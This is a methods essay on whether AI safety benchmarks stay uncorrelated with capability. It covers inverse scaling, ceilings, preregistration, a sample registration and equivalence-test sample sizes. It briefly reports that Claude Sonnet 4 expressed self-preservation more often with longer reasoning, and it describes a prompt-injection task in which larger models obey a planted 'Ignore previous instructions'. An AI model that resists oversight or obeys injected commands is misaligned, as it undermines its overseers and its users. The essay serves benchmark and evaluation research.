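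Wei and colleagues speculate, without testing it, that these tasks contain an easier task that distracts from the real one. One NeQA question asks what a beagle is not a type of, a dog or a pigeon. A small model guesses. A medium-sized model connects beagles with dogs, misses the "not" and answers wrongly. A large enough model also takes the "not" into account and answers correctly.

Performance can also improve with scale and then get worse. In Prompt Injection, the task closest to a safety test, a model has to copy or capitalise sentences, one of which contains a command such as "Ignore previous instructions". The smallest models could not do the copying. Performance improved up to about 10²¹ training operations, then got worse in every series as models became good enough at following instructions to obey the planted command. A builder whose panel included models on both sides of the peak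 could have found no trend.

The relationship between capability and scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, has similarly reversed. McKenzie and colleagues cite it as an early case of larger models giving fewer correct answers. In Ren and colleagues' 2024 results, stronger chat models did better on its multiple-choice version. By then the models had changed in training as well as size, so the later results do more than extend the earlier comparison to larger models.

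There is less evidence from recent models. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) ran nine of the eleven contest tasks on three models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini. They varied how long each model reasoned before answering, not the size of the model. Accuracy mostly stayed level or rose with longer reasoning, and on several tasks it was close to perfect throughout. But three models from two developers are too few to show a trend with capability, and there seems to be no public re-test on a range of 2025 or 2026 models ordered by size or capability.

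Inverse trends also persist in ordinary benchmarks. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems on which larger models do worse than smaller ones across four open model families. These problems make up 3.9% to 11.3% of each benchmark, depending on the benchmark. The paper selected them by their results, so some probably show the trend by chance.

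### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measures how much less accurate benchmark predictions become when they are extrapolated to stronger models. It compares 11 methods of estimating a model's accuracy on a whole benchmark from its answers to 50 items. Most such methods use models with complete results to learn how answers to a few items predict the total. The comparison covers 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models for each. In one design, the complete results came from a random three-quarters of the models, and the methods predicted the accuracy of the rest. In the other, the complete results came from the weakest half, and the methods predicted the accuracy of the top 30%.

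The table gives the average distance between predicted and true accuracy, in percentage points.

| Method | Random split | From weaker to stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random items | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on 50 random items | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random sets of items | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Regression, corrected with the new model's own answers | 3.3 | 4.0 |

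The method that had been most accurate on the random split now had nearly three times the error of simply averaging the 50 answers. Larger samples of items hardly helped it. With 200 items, its error was still 11.1 points, while the plain average's error fell to 2.0. Errors also tended to be larger for models whose pattern of right and wrong answers differed from that of the earlier models.

Zhang and colleagues split the models by accuracy on the benchmark itself, not by release date, so every model they predicted was better than every model they used for fitting. This is a harsher test than a real later cohort, which overlaps with its predecessors. The study also predicted a total from some of its parts, not a safety score from a capability score, but a capability-adjusted score for a new model likewise relies on a prediction fitted to older ones. The corrected regression stayed accurate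 because it used the new model's own answers to correct the old prediction.

Extrapolation does sometimes work. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) summarises models' benchmark results in a few capability scores and fits an S-shaped curve from those scores to performance on harder tasks. It reports that curves fitted only to models weaker than GPT-3.5 precisely predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tasks. GPT-4 already existed, but the paper also registers its fitted curves so that they can be tested on future models. However, it predicts capabilities, which general capability ought to predict. A safety score with no trend is much harder to forecast, because a flat stretch is compatible with a later rise, a later fall or neither.

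### Ceilings and floors

An S-shaped curve is almost level at both ends. If every model in the panel is at the bottom, where none can do what the benchmark requires, the scores look flat until later models start to climb. The scores also look flat if every model in a later cohort is at the top, even though greater capability produced those high scores.

A short calculation shows how quickly a ceiling hides a trend. Let p be the chance that a model answers an item safely, and suppose that each extra unit of capability raises the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by 1. This is an S-shaped curve whose slope is p(1 − p). On a benchmark of m independent items, the random error in a model's score has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/m). Dividing the slope by the error gives

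slope / error = √(m·p(1 − p)).

With 200 items, this ratio is 7.1 for a model that answers half of them safely, 3.1 at 95% and 1.4 at 99%. Capability affects the log-odds equally in all three cases, but near the top a one-unit change in log-odds moves the score by little more than the noise. A cohort of models scoring in that range can easily show a correlation near zero between capability and the safety score.

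The Modus Tollens task went from a steep trend to this kind of flatness. In the contest's model series, accuracy fell from almost perfect in small models to almost zero in large ones. When Wei and colleagues added a worked example with step-by-step reasoning, PaLM was nearly perfect at every size. The three 2025 models tested by Gema and colleagues stayed above 98% at every reasoning length.

A ceiling can weaken a correlation even when it affects only some models. Wang and colleagues first measured resistance to jailbreaks with a single role-play prompt, and 11 of 22 models refused every request. After adjustment for capability, this measure correlated at 0.50 with AgentHarm scores. Averaging over three jailbreak prompts left no model at the maximum, and the correlation rose to 0.72. The extra prompts also added data and variety, so the ceiling may not explain the whole difference.

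The capability score can also hit a ceiling. According to Gema and colleagues, models can typically solve the problems in GSM8K, one of the benchmarks in Ren and colleagues' capability score, with little or no extended reasoning. If all the models in a cohort score near the top on the capability benchmarks, their capability ranks are mostly noise and won't correlate with their safety scores, so the safety benchmark looks flat whatever its true relation to capability.

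### Changes in training and inference

A capability score combines several abilities into one number, which works well while those abilities rise together. Suppose a safety score goes up by 5 points for each unit of knowledge, because the model recognises more hazards, and down by 5 for each unit of reasoning, because the model gets better at working out what a user wants from an indirect request. In a panel where every model has equal amounts of both, the two effects cancel and the benchmark is flat. Then developers find a way to add 2 units of reasoning without adding knowledge. The new models' capability scores rise and their safety scores fall by 10 points. The original flatness was real, but it depended on knowledge and reasoning rising together, and the new training methods changed that.

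Something like this is possible given the 2024 data. Among 77 base models, Ruan and colleagues found that the first principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance in benchmark results. A second component gave most weight to mathematics and programming. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, are mainly meant to improve on these abilities. A score made only from knowledge tests would miss still more. Wang and colleagues warn that their composite of two such tests, MMLU and GPQA, does not measure tool use or planning, which matter for AI agents.

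Changing how people run a model, for example by changing the prompt, can alter a trend without any retraining. PaLM had got worse with size on four of the contest tasks. When Wei and colleagues put one solved example before each question, three of those trends turned upwards at the largest size and the fourth became flat. Worked examples with step-by-step reasoning made performance rise with size on four tasks, although on one of them, Redefine, mainly because the smaller models got worse.

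A reasoning model's scores also depend on how long it reasons. Gema and colleagues asked models how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has, and added irrelevant probabilities to the question. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with long reasoning. On questions about traits such as power-seeking and self-preservation, most results changed little with reasoning length, but Claude Sonnet 4 expressed self-preservation more often as it reasoned for longer.

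A reasoning model's safety and capability scores therefore both depend on how long the tester lets it reason. If the construction panel answered directly and the later cohort reasons at length, a new correlation could come from the later models being stronger or from their longer reasoning. Testing some later models with reasoning switched off, where the developer allows it, would help separate the two causes.

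Developers may also train their models on a benchmark's items or close imitations of them. This breaks the condition in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) that evaluation data be independent of the models.

### A changed mix of developers

Flatness can fail even if no developer changes how it handles safety. In an invented example, developer A's models always score 90 on a safety benchmark, and developer B's always score 60.

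| Developer | Capability in the construction panel | Capability in the later cohort | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 90 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 3 | 60 |

In the construction panel, both developers have the same spread of capability, so a model's capability doesn't predict who made it, and the correlation between capability and safety score is exactly zero. In the later cohort, every model from A is more capable than every model from B, so capability now predicts the developer, which determines the safety score. Across the six later models, the rank correlation is 0.89 and the ordinary correlation is 0.87. A fitted line rises by 9.7 points per unit of capability, although neither developer's safety score varies with capability.

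Pooling the old and new models would obscure the change, because the rank correlation across all twelve is 0.35, below Ren and colleagues' cut-off of 0.40.

Whether this result refutes the claim that the benchmark is independent of capability depends on what the claim was. A leaderboard reader wants to know whether stronger models tend to have higher safety scores. In the later cohort they do, so the claim fails as a claim about leaderboards. This affects, for example, an analyst who tracks the average safety score of the most capable models available. In the construction panel, one model from each developer tied for most capable, and their average safety score was 75. In the later cohort, the most capable model is A's, with a safety score of 90. The analyst would report a 15-point gain due entirely to B falling behind in capability.

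The example is consistent with the causal version of the claim, that making a model more capable does not by itself change its safety score. Developer A's models went from a capability of 3 to 6, and their safety score stayed at 90. Neither developer could use the benchmark for safetywashing by scaling up a model.

Real data would give weaker support for the causal reading, because comparing one developer's models is not an experiment. Developer A might have relaxed its safety training while greater capability raised scores, so that the two effects cancelled out. Capability could also affect safety through the developer as a whole, for instance if a company that sells stronger models can afford a larger safety team.

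Pooling models from different developers can also hide a dependence on capability. Suppose developer A's models have capabilities 1, 2 and 3 and score 70, 80 and 90, while developer B's have capabilities 4, 5 and 6 and score 60, 70 and 80. Each developer gains 10 points per unit of capability, yet the rank correlation across all six models is −0.03. A builder who saw only the pooled correlation would call the benchmark flat, even though either developer could raise its score by scaling up. The pooled correlation would also change as soon as A released a model as strong as B's. A builder making the causal claim therefore has to check the trend within each developer as well.

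Developers differ enough in safety for the mix of developers in a panel to matter. In a panel of 41 models, Wang and colleagues adjusted safety ranks for capability, then compared developers with at least three models each. The developer accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in how often models avoided blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios, and for more than half in resistance to jailbreaks. Among models from the same developer, correlations between safety and capability averaged near zero. The shares of variation are rough because each developer contributed only a few models and the capability measure was narrow. But with differences of this size, a benchmark's pooled correlation could change considerably if two or three developers moved ahead or dropped out.

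## How to choose the later models and fix the test in advance

A benchmark's correlation with capability can change when two or three developers' models become more capable than the rest, and it can also change depending on which test models the builder picks. A fair test of whether the benchmark stays independent of capability therefore needs a rule for which models count and an analysis plan that leaves no choices open, both written before the scores are in. Recording such a plan publicly, with a date, before seeing any results is called preregistration.

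### Four kinds of test set

The simplest check is to hold some models back while choosing the items, then measure the correlation on those models. The choice of held-back models determines what the check can rule out. The table lists the choices from weakest to strongest.

| Test models | What the test can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A random part of the existing models | Flatness that came only from fitting the items to particular models | Quirks that related models share, and any change over time |
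| One developer's models at a time | Flatness that depends on having seen a sibling of each test model | Any change over time |
| Existing models released after a cut-off date | Flatness that newer models have already broken | Choices the builder made knowing the later results |
| Models released after registration | Choices the builder made knowing the later results | Training on the items, and changes after the test ends |

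A random split is weak mainly because models come in families. Eight of the 26 chat models in Ren and colleagues' 2024 panel were different sizes of Qwen1.5. If a builder had split that panel randomly in half, the chance of all eight landing in the same half would have been about 0.2%. Almost certainly, some Qwen1.5 models would have been used to choose the items and others to test the selection, although they all had much the same training data and responded to odd wording in the same way.

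Leaving out one developer at a time removes this overlap. The builder chooses items without using developer A's models, scores A's models on those items, repeats this for every other developer, and computes the correlation across all the held-out scores. Each round produces a slightly different set of items, so this tests the builder's method rather than the finished benchmark. The held-out models are still not fully independent of the others, since some developers train on the output of a competitor's models.

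A split by release date brings in newer training methods, but the builder can still adjust the test after seeing the data. The same problem arises when models are split by training computation, as Ruan and colleagues did. They fitted curves to 47 models that used no more computation than Llama 2 7B, and tested the curves on 30 that used more. On the arithmetic tasks, this cut-off left so many near-perfect models in the fitting set that prediction was trivial, so they lowered it to a quarter of its original value. This made the test harder, but an analyst who wanted the benchmark to pass could have moved the cut-off to make it easier. They also repeated some analyses with the held-out share ranging from 60% down to 5%. A builder who splits by release date can likewise repeat the test with different cut-off dates and report the result for each.

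*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) describes its benchmark as retrospective. It proposes a stronger test in which researchers would timestamp the model weights, prompts and forecasts before collecting the papers that the forecasts are about.

Registering the test before the models come out is also stronger than registering it after release but before running them. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, froze six plans between 31 August and 15 September, each before any held-out result for its model. Later plans drew on lessons from earlier models. This is good practice, but when a model is already available, readers have to trust that nobody ran the test early. The same problem arises when a developer builds its own safety benchmark, because its staff may have run the items on unreleased models for months.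 The registration should therefore state which unreleased models the builders had access to.

The weaker tests are still worth running first because they need no new models. If a benchmark fails on a random split, it isn't worth waiting a year to test it on later models.

### Freezing the items, the scorer and the capability score

AsPredicted, a website that stores dated study plans, has an eight-field form that Thomas and colleagues adapted for experiments with language models. Their version is a good starting point for a flatness test, although they designed it for a single later model.

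A builder can first fix the items and the scoring program with a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file. The string changes if anyone alters a single character of the file. For each external test, *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a study of conflicting information, recorded hashes along with the system, the data files, the scorer and the hypotheses before producing any model output on the test, then ran the test once. A hash also lets a builder commit to items without publishing them, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

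A hash shows that a file is unchanged, but not when somebody wrote it. The date has to come from an outside party such as a registry, because a date in a project's own version history comes from the author's computer. At least one audit of newer models relied on notes that had no independent timestamp.

If a language model grades the answers, it is part of the scorer. A commercial grader may change or disappear before the test ends, so a stored copy of an open model is safer. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a useful precaution for the models under test. Its program compared the model identifier returned with every answer to the registered one and stopped if they differed.

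The builder also has to fix the formula for the capability score in advance, because rerunning principal component analysis on the later cohort would change the score's scale. The registration should list the benchmarks, their versions, the weights, and the means and standard deviations used for rescaling. The builder should then apply these unchanged to the later models. Ruan and colleagues handled their held-out models this way.

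Even with frozen weights, noise in the capability scores will pull the measured correlation towards zero if the later models reach the ceiling of the capability benchmarks. If a share r of the variance in the cohort's capability scores reflects real differences between models, the measured correlation is about √r times the true one. A true correlation of 0.6 would be measured as about 0.42 if r is 0.5, and about 0.27 if r is 0.2.

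Test designers keep a scale usable over time with anchors, which are tests that both older and newer candidates take and that still separate them. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built such a scale to measure how fast the price of a given level of AI capability falls. Let s be a model's score on a benchmark as a proportion, θ its capability, d the benchmark's difficulty and a how sharply the benchmark separates models. Then

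log(s / (1 − s)) = a × (θ − d) + error.

The fit covers 782 models and 64 benchmarks. Zhu estimated a and d for the anchors first, held them fixed, and placed every other benchmark on the same scale.

The anchors must not saturate, because a saturated benchmark can't reliably rank strong models. If we ignore the error, a model with capability 4 scores 99.3% on an easy benchmark with a = 1 and d = −1, and a model with capability 5 scores 99.8%, so a few unlucky answers could reverse their order. On a harder benchmark with d = 3, the same two models score 73% and 88%. Existing models with capabilities 1 and 2 score 12% and 27% on the harder benchmark, so the builder can estimate its difficulty before stronger models arrive. Real scores are noisy, so that estimate requires many more than two models.

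Zhu fixed the rule for choosing anchors before fitting the scale. A benchmark needed at least ten scored models on each side of 1 July 2024, and the later models' scores needed a standard deviation of at least 10 percentage points. Ten benchmarks qualified. Zhu's separate test for saturation counts a benchmark as saturated once half of the most capable tenth of models score within 5 points of the maximum. By that test, three of the ten saturated during the period studied: HellaSwag in 2023, the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark in 2025, and a set of mock competition problems in 2026. HellaSwag qualified despite saturating before the cut-off date, presumably because weaker models released later kept the scores spread out. For a flatness test, it would be better to apply the spread rule to the strongest existing models and to register harder benchmarks in reserve.

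The choice of anchors matters more for a slope than for a rank correlation. On six of the ten anchors, models released in different years scored differently even when their overall capability was the same, which could mean that some had trained on the questions. When Zhu removed those six, the ranking of 496 models hardly changed (the rank correlation between the old and new scales was 0.998). But the typical slope of log price on capability, uncorrected for error in the capability estimates, fell from 1.00 to 0.48. A builder who states the flatness margin as a slope therefore also needs to fix the anchors in advance. Rankings could change more among a dozen closely matched models than they did among these 496 very different ones.

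### Which models count and how to run them

Thomas and colleagues say a third party should be able to read the registration and decide whether any new release qualifies. They recommend naming model families and setting checkable thresholds, such as price or a minimum benchmark score. Their own registration covered "mid-tier" chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that were available on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many developers' models. It excluded special-purpose models and those labelled mini, lite, nano or small. These rules still leave room for argument, since both a Claude Opus model and Google's cheaper Gemini Flash counted as mid-tier.

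Excluding small models would be a mistake in a flatness test, because a narrower range of capability lowers the correlation. The cohort also needs a limit on the number of models from each family, or a developer that releases eight sizes at once could dominate the result. One workable rule is to include the smallest model, the largest and one in the middle from each family.

The test should automatically include any new model family that meets the other criteria, because a new developer with unfamiliar training methods is the kind of case in which the benchmark might not stay independent of capability. The builder can register a second analysis without the new family to show how much it affects the result.

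Many models can reason for a longer or shorter time before answering, so one model can have several safety scores. Zhu handled a similar problem in the price data by weighting each of a model's k reasoning settings by 1/k. In a flatness test, it is simpler to register one main setting, such as the developer's default, and use it for both the safety and the capability benchmarks. The limit on output length also needs to be set in advance. Thomas and colleagues allowed 512 tokens (word fragments) for most single-item prompts and got no usable results from Gemini 3 Pro Preview in any of their set-ups. They don't explain why, but a model that reasons at length can use up such a limit before it answers.

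The rule for handling answers that the scorer cannot read can by itself create or remove a trend between capability and safety scores.

| | Safe | Unsafe | Unreadable | Score if dropped | Score if counted as unsafe | Score if counted as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 60 | 20 | 20 | 75% | 60% | 80% |
| Strong model | 75 | 25 | 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Dropping the unreadable answers makes the two models' scores look similar, counting them as unsafe favours the strong model, and counting them as safe favours the weak one. Any of these rules could be reasonable, so the builder has to choose one before seeing the results.

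Thomas and colleagues reran each invalid answer once with the same settings, dropped it if it failed again, and discarded a model if more than half of its answers were invalid. Discarding models is riskier in a flatness test, because those that cannot follow a format are probably mostly weak, and losing them narrows the range of capability. Refusals need their own rule, because on many safety benchmarks a refusal is correct for some items and wrong for others. The registration should also state whether a request blocked by a developer's separate filter counts as a refusal by the model.

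### When to stop and what to do if the plan fails

An analyst who computes the correlation after every release, and stops the first time it falls inside the margin, gives the benchmark many chances to pass. The registration should therefore name a closing date and rule out computing the correlation before then. The number of models released by that date is uncertain, so the registration also needs a minimum number and a rule for what happens if too few are released.

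Zhu's paper shows how much an end date can matter. The first version covered January 2025 to August 2026 and found that prices, adjusted for capability, fell by 0.73 a year on a logarithmic scale. August was the only month whose prices came from live rather than archived web pages. After seeing the August result, Zhu overruled an earlier rule and ended the period in July, which reduced the estimated decline to 0.51 a year. The reason is persuasive, because the median price change among the 203 models priced in both months was zero. But readers can judge the decision only because the revised paper reports both figures and the overruled rule.

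Other plans will need changes too. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, the researchers found a measurement flaw while a later test was under way. They wrote a dated amendment before reading any of that test's answers or scores, and kept the original metrics next to the corrected ones. The plan for the third study in *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) requires a separate set of records for any repair that alters the requests, the parsing, the scoring or the order of calls. Either approach lets a builder fix a broken scorer without hiding the result the original plan would have given.

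*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) describes preregistration as "a claim about ordering" and discloses where its own ordering was imperfect, including five claims the researchers had collected before writing the plan. The equivalent disclosure in a flatness test is a list of every model whose safety scores the benchmark's builders have already seen.

A builder could also register ten benchmarks privately and publish only the one that stays flat. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that preregistration in general has this problem, and point out that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans and the Open Science Framework, another registry, makes plans public after a set period.

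### A registered test on the next model

The closest precedent for this procedure is Thomas and colleagues' experiment on p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it produces the desired finding. They propose that a researcher finalize the method using current models, register both the method and the set of eligible future models, and then run the method on the first eligible model released. They tested this idea on the peer-review and food-diary tasks already described, neither of which had a real effect.

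The 11 set-ups asked the question in different ways. One used a plain prompt, and five changed the wording by asking the model to consider evidence for the desired answer, giving detailed instructions, adding slanted hints, showing labelled examples, or describing the desired conclusion as promising. Two changed how randomly the model chose its words, and the remaining three put ten items into each prompt. The 20 models were released between August 2025 and May 2026, 14 of them before the registration on 25 March 2026 and six after.

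In the review task, 73.9% of false effects did not carry over to the next model (95% interval 53.5% to 87.5%), compared with 72.7% in the diary task (58.2% to 83.7%). These intervals are probably too narrow because they were calculated as if the set-ups were independent. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 11% to 13% of the reviews as AI-written in all three ten-item set-ups, which counts as three false effects but may be a single quirk. When the researchers looked at one developer's models at a time, at least half of the false effects still disappeared, though the numbers were small.

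Most of those comparisons were retrospective. The registered test used Grok 4.20, which came out on 31 March, six days after the registration. xAI had almost certainly trained it by then, but Thomas and colleagues had not been able to run it. Of the seven false effects on the model just before the registration, only one recurred on Grok 4.20, in the diary task with highly random word choice.

The baseline for this result was GPT 5.4, which came out shortly before the registration but was missing from the registered list of earlier models. If the baseline is instead GPT 5.3 Chat, the release before it, the published results show five false effects, none of which carried over. The conclusion is the same with either baseline, but it is based on a single later model.

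Waiting for a new model without registering the test in advance would not have given the same protection. Grok 4.20 produced false effects of its own in two set-ups on the review task and three on the diary task, and a researcher who tried all 11 set-ups on it could have reported any of them. Four of the six later models produced at least one false effect.

Thomas and colleagues also checked the safeguard's power, the chance of detecting an effect that exists, because a safeguard that suppressed real effects too would be useless. They resampled the diary items so that the second day was lower in 55% to 95% of cases. They then compared how often they detected the effect again with the next model and with the same model on freshly sampled items. The intervals for the two rates overlapped at every effect size, which is reassuring but does not show that the rates are equal.

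A researcher who registered on a random day in the study period would have waited only 14.5 days on average for the next eligible model, with a median of 10.3 days.

Benchmark builders testing for independence from capability can adopt the dated commitment, the eligibility rules and the treatment of invalid answers almost unchanged. They can also apply the method to past releases to see how often a finding of independence would have held on later models. But their test needs far more later models. Thomas and colleagues could test an effect on one model because each model judged 100 items, which served as the sample. A correlation with capability is measured across models, so each new model adds only one data point.

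A single new model can contradict the claim that safety scores don't vary with capability only if its score is extreme. Suppose 30 existing models average 60 on the safety benchmark, with no trend and a typical scatter of 10 points around the fitted line. For a new model three standard deviations above their average capability, the 95% prediction interval runs from about 36 to 84. If scores actually rose by 5 points per standard deviation of capability, the new model's expected score would be 75, well inside that interval.

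Getting enough models takes time. Under the eligibility rules of Thomas and colleagues, 20 models qualified over 293 days. Models would accumulate faster for a flatness test that admits more developers and smaller models.

Noise makes a real effect harder to find, which hurts a p-hacker but helps a benchmark builder who wants to find no correlation with capability. Careless scoring or a saturated capability score, for example, makes any correlation look weaker. The preregistration therefore has to include checks that the test could have detected a trend.

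### Registered predictions for many later models

Ruan and colleagues provide a precedent for testing a claim about many models. In May 2024, the first version of their paper included fitted formulas for predicting performance from capability scores, and they promised to check them after four months. By 1 September they had collected 20 newer models from eight families, including Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 405B. By their estimation method, Llama 3.1 405B took roughly 400 times as much training computation as the largest models used for fitting.

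The formulas accurately predicted the newer models' performance on subtraction, multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, four tasks that other researchers had thought hard to predict from smaller models. The forecasts for school mathematics problems were reasonable overall. They were "a bit off" for models prompted without worked reasoning, but still better than forecasts based on training computation.

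This shows that researchers can register a cross-model relationship as an exact formula and test it on a sizeable set of models within months. For a flatness test, the builder would need to register stricter terms, with a number in place of a judgement such as "a bit off" and a fixed rule for which models the analyst collects later.

### A sample registration

Breakwater is an invented benchmark of 300 harmful requests and 300 harmless ones with similar wording. The dates and thresholds are examples. The builder would fill in the fields in square brackets before registering.

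| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Breakwater scores are flat with respect to capability on models released after registration. |
| Date and prior access | Registered publicly on 2 November 2026. The builders have no access to unreleased models. The attached list names every model they have scored. |
| Items and scorer | Version 1.0 of the items, the grading prompt and the parsing code, with hashes attached. A stored open-weight model grades the answers. The items stay private until the cohort closes. |
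| Safety score | The average of two percentages: harmful requests refused and harmless requests answered. |
| Capability score | Version 1.0, based on six anchor benchmarks and two harder ones, with all parameters fitted on the construction panel and never refitted. An anchor drops out for every model if a third of the cohort scores within 5 points of its maximum. |
| Eligible models | General-purpose chat models from any developer, released from 3 November 2026 to 31 October 2027 and publicly available by paid access or as open weights. Modified versions by third parties do not count. |
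| Sizes | At most three per family: the smallest, the largest and the one nearest the middle by price. |
| New families | Included if they meet the rules above. A second analysis leaves them out. |
| Settings | The developer's default reasoning setting for both safety and capability benchmarks, with a limit of 16,000 output tokens. A second analysis switches reasoning off where possible. |
| Refusals and unreadable answers | A request blocked by a developer's filter counts as refused. The builders rerun an unreadable answer once, then count it as wrong. A second analysis drops such answers. |
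| Closing date | 31 October 2027. Nobody computes the correlation earlier. |
| Main analysis | Spearman's rank correlation between safety score and capability score across the cohort. A second analysis measures the trend within each developer. |
| Checks on the cohort | Minimum number of models: [number]. Minimum spread of capability scores: [value]. Minimum spread of safety scores: [value]. |
| Flatness margin | [largest correlation, positive or negative, that counts as flat] |
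| Verdict rule | [conditions for "flat", "not flat" and "inconclusive"] |
| Changes | Dated public amendments only. The builders report the result under the original plan next to any amended result. |

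## How many later models are needed, and what counts as a pass

The registration for Breakwater, the invented benchmark, still has blanks for the minimum number of models, the flatness margin and the verdict rule. The builder has to choose all three together, because a narrower margin takes more models to test, and the supply of new models is limited.

### Why "no significant correlation" does not show flatness

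If a benchmark counts as flat whenever its correlation with capability in the later cohort is not statistically significant, a builder can improve the chance of a pass by testing fewer models. A correlation is significant at the 5% level if one at least as large would turn up less than 5% of the time when the true correlation is zero. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5. With 12 models, only an observed correlation beyond about 0.57 is significant, so the benchmark passes 62% of the time. It passes 36% of the time with 21 models and almost never with 93.

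Researchers in other fields often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result. Wang and colleagues avoid this mistake in their audit of agent-safety benchmarks. They calculate that 18 models give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is at least 0.62, and they say their null results don't rule out sizeable associations.

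### Equivalence testing

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that the correlation is at least as large as the margin unless the data show otherwise. The method comes from drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one.

The usual version consists of two one-sided tests. With a margin of 0.3, the benchmark passes if the observed correlation is significantly below 0.3 and significantly above −0.3, each at the 5% level. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie wholly between −0.3 and 0.3. A 90% interval is enough because it leaves 5% on each side and the true correlation cannot be both too high and too low, so the chance of wrongly passing a benchmark is at most 5%.

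To calculate the interval, an analyst first applies Fisher's transformation, which stretches the scale of correlations so that the sampling error is roughly normal and about the same size everywhere:

z = ½ · ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with standard error 1/√(n − 3),

where r is the observed correlation and n the number of models. The analyst adds and subtracts 1.645 standard errors for a 90% interval, or 1.96 for a 95% interval, and converts the ends back with r = (e²ᶻ − 1)/(e²ᶻ + 1).

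With 21 models and an observed correlation of 0, Fisher's z is 0 and its standard error is 1/√18, or 0.236. The 95% interval is ±0.46 on Fisher's scale, which converts to correlations of ±0.43, and the 90% interval converts to ±0.37. Both intervals extend beyond ±0.3, so a benchmark with no observed correlation would fail with a margin of 0.3.

Rank correlations vary slightly more from sample to sample. Bonett and Wright (2000) proposed an improved standard error for them in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*. *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients* gives the formula as √((1 + r²/2)/(n − 3)). The correction is zero at a correlation of 0, 2% at 0.3 and 6% at 0.5, so the examples below omit it unless noted.

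### The number of models

With a margin of 0.3, an observed correlation of exactly 0 passes only if there are at least 32 models. To pass, 1.645/√(n − 3) has to be smaller than the margin on Fisher's scale, which is 0.3095, so n − 3 has to exceed 28.2. With 32 models, only observed correlations within 0.004 of zero pass, and a benchmark with a true correlation of 0 would fall in that range less than 2% of the time.

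A sensible plan needs enough power, which in an equivalence test is the chance that a truly flat benchmark passes. For 80% power when the true correlation is 0, the requirement is

n = 3 + ((1.645 + 1.282) / margin on Fisher's scale)².

The 1.282 allows a 10% chance of failing on each side. A margin of 0.3 requires 93 models, and with 93 models any observed correlation within about 0.135 of zero passes. For example, an observed correlation of 0.1 passes because its 90% interval, −0.07 to 0.27, stays within the margin. An observed 0.2 fails because its interval runs from 0.03 to 0.36, which exceeds 0.3.

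A benchmark can also be flat when its correlation isn't exactly 0, but the test then needs more models. The table uses the same method, and its figures for margins of 0.2 and 0.3 agree with those in *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* (Shieh and Hutson, 2021).

| Margin | Fewest models with which an observed 0 passes | 80% power if the true correlation is 0 | If it is 0.1 | If it is 0.2 |
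|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 69 | 212 | 593 | Impossible |
| 0.3 | 32 | 93 | 145 | 546 |
| 0.4 | 19 | 51 | 64 | 130 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 32 | 36 | 55 |

These figures assume an ordinary correlation between normally distributed scores, but they are approximately right for rank correlations too. *Thermal Perceptual Thresholds are typical in Autism Spectrum Disorder* used an equivalence test on rank correlations with a margin of 0.30 and 142 participants. Its simulations gave a power of 95.1%, and the formula gives 95.5%.

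Shieh and Hutson object that the two one-sided tests can never pass anything in a small sample. They propose choosing the cut-off so that the chance of a wrong pass at the margin is exactly 5%, however small the sample. With 25 cases and a margin of 0.2, their test passes any observed correlation within 0.021 of zero. This solves the formal problem, but it would be a poor choice for a benchmark because a pass would hardly distinguish a true correlation of 0 from one of 0.2. In their simulations, the first passes about 8% of the time and the second 5%. Even with an observed correlation of zero, the 90% interval would still run from −0.34 to 0.34. With 200 cases, the two methods give almost identical results.

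### Models from the same developer

All of these numbers are based on the assumption that models are independent, but a second model from the same developer usually adds less information than the first. Geneticists have the same problem with related individuals. *Confidence intervals for validation statistics with data truncation in genomic prediction* uses the standard error 1/√(n − 3) but notes that genetic evaluations violate its assumption of independent samples.

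A rough correction is easy to derive for a benchmark whose true correlation is 0. Scale capability x and safety y to mean 0 and variance 1, so that the observed correlation is about the average of the products xᵢyᵢ. Let two models from the same developer have a correlation of a in capability and b in safety. If capability and safety are unrelated, the products for those two models have a covariance of a × b, and products for models from different developers have a covariance of 0. With m models from each developer, every product overlaps with m − 1 others, so the variance of the observed correlation grows by a factor of

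1 + (m − 1) × a × b.

With four models per developer, a capability correlation of 0.4 and a safety correlation of 0.6, the factor is 1 + 3 × 0.24, or 1.72. A margin of 0.3 then requires 3 + 90 × 1.72, or about 158 models, instead of 93.

Only the product of the two correlations matters. If a developer's models all score alike on safety but range from very weak to very strong, a is near 0 and the dependence adds almost nothing to the number of models needed. This is why Breakwater's rule of taking the smallest, middle and largest model from each family helps. With three models per developer and a = 0.1, the factor is 1.12, and about 104 models are enough.

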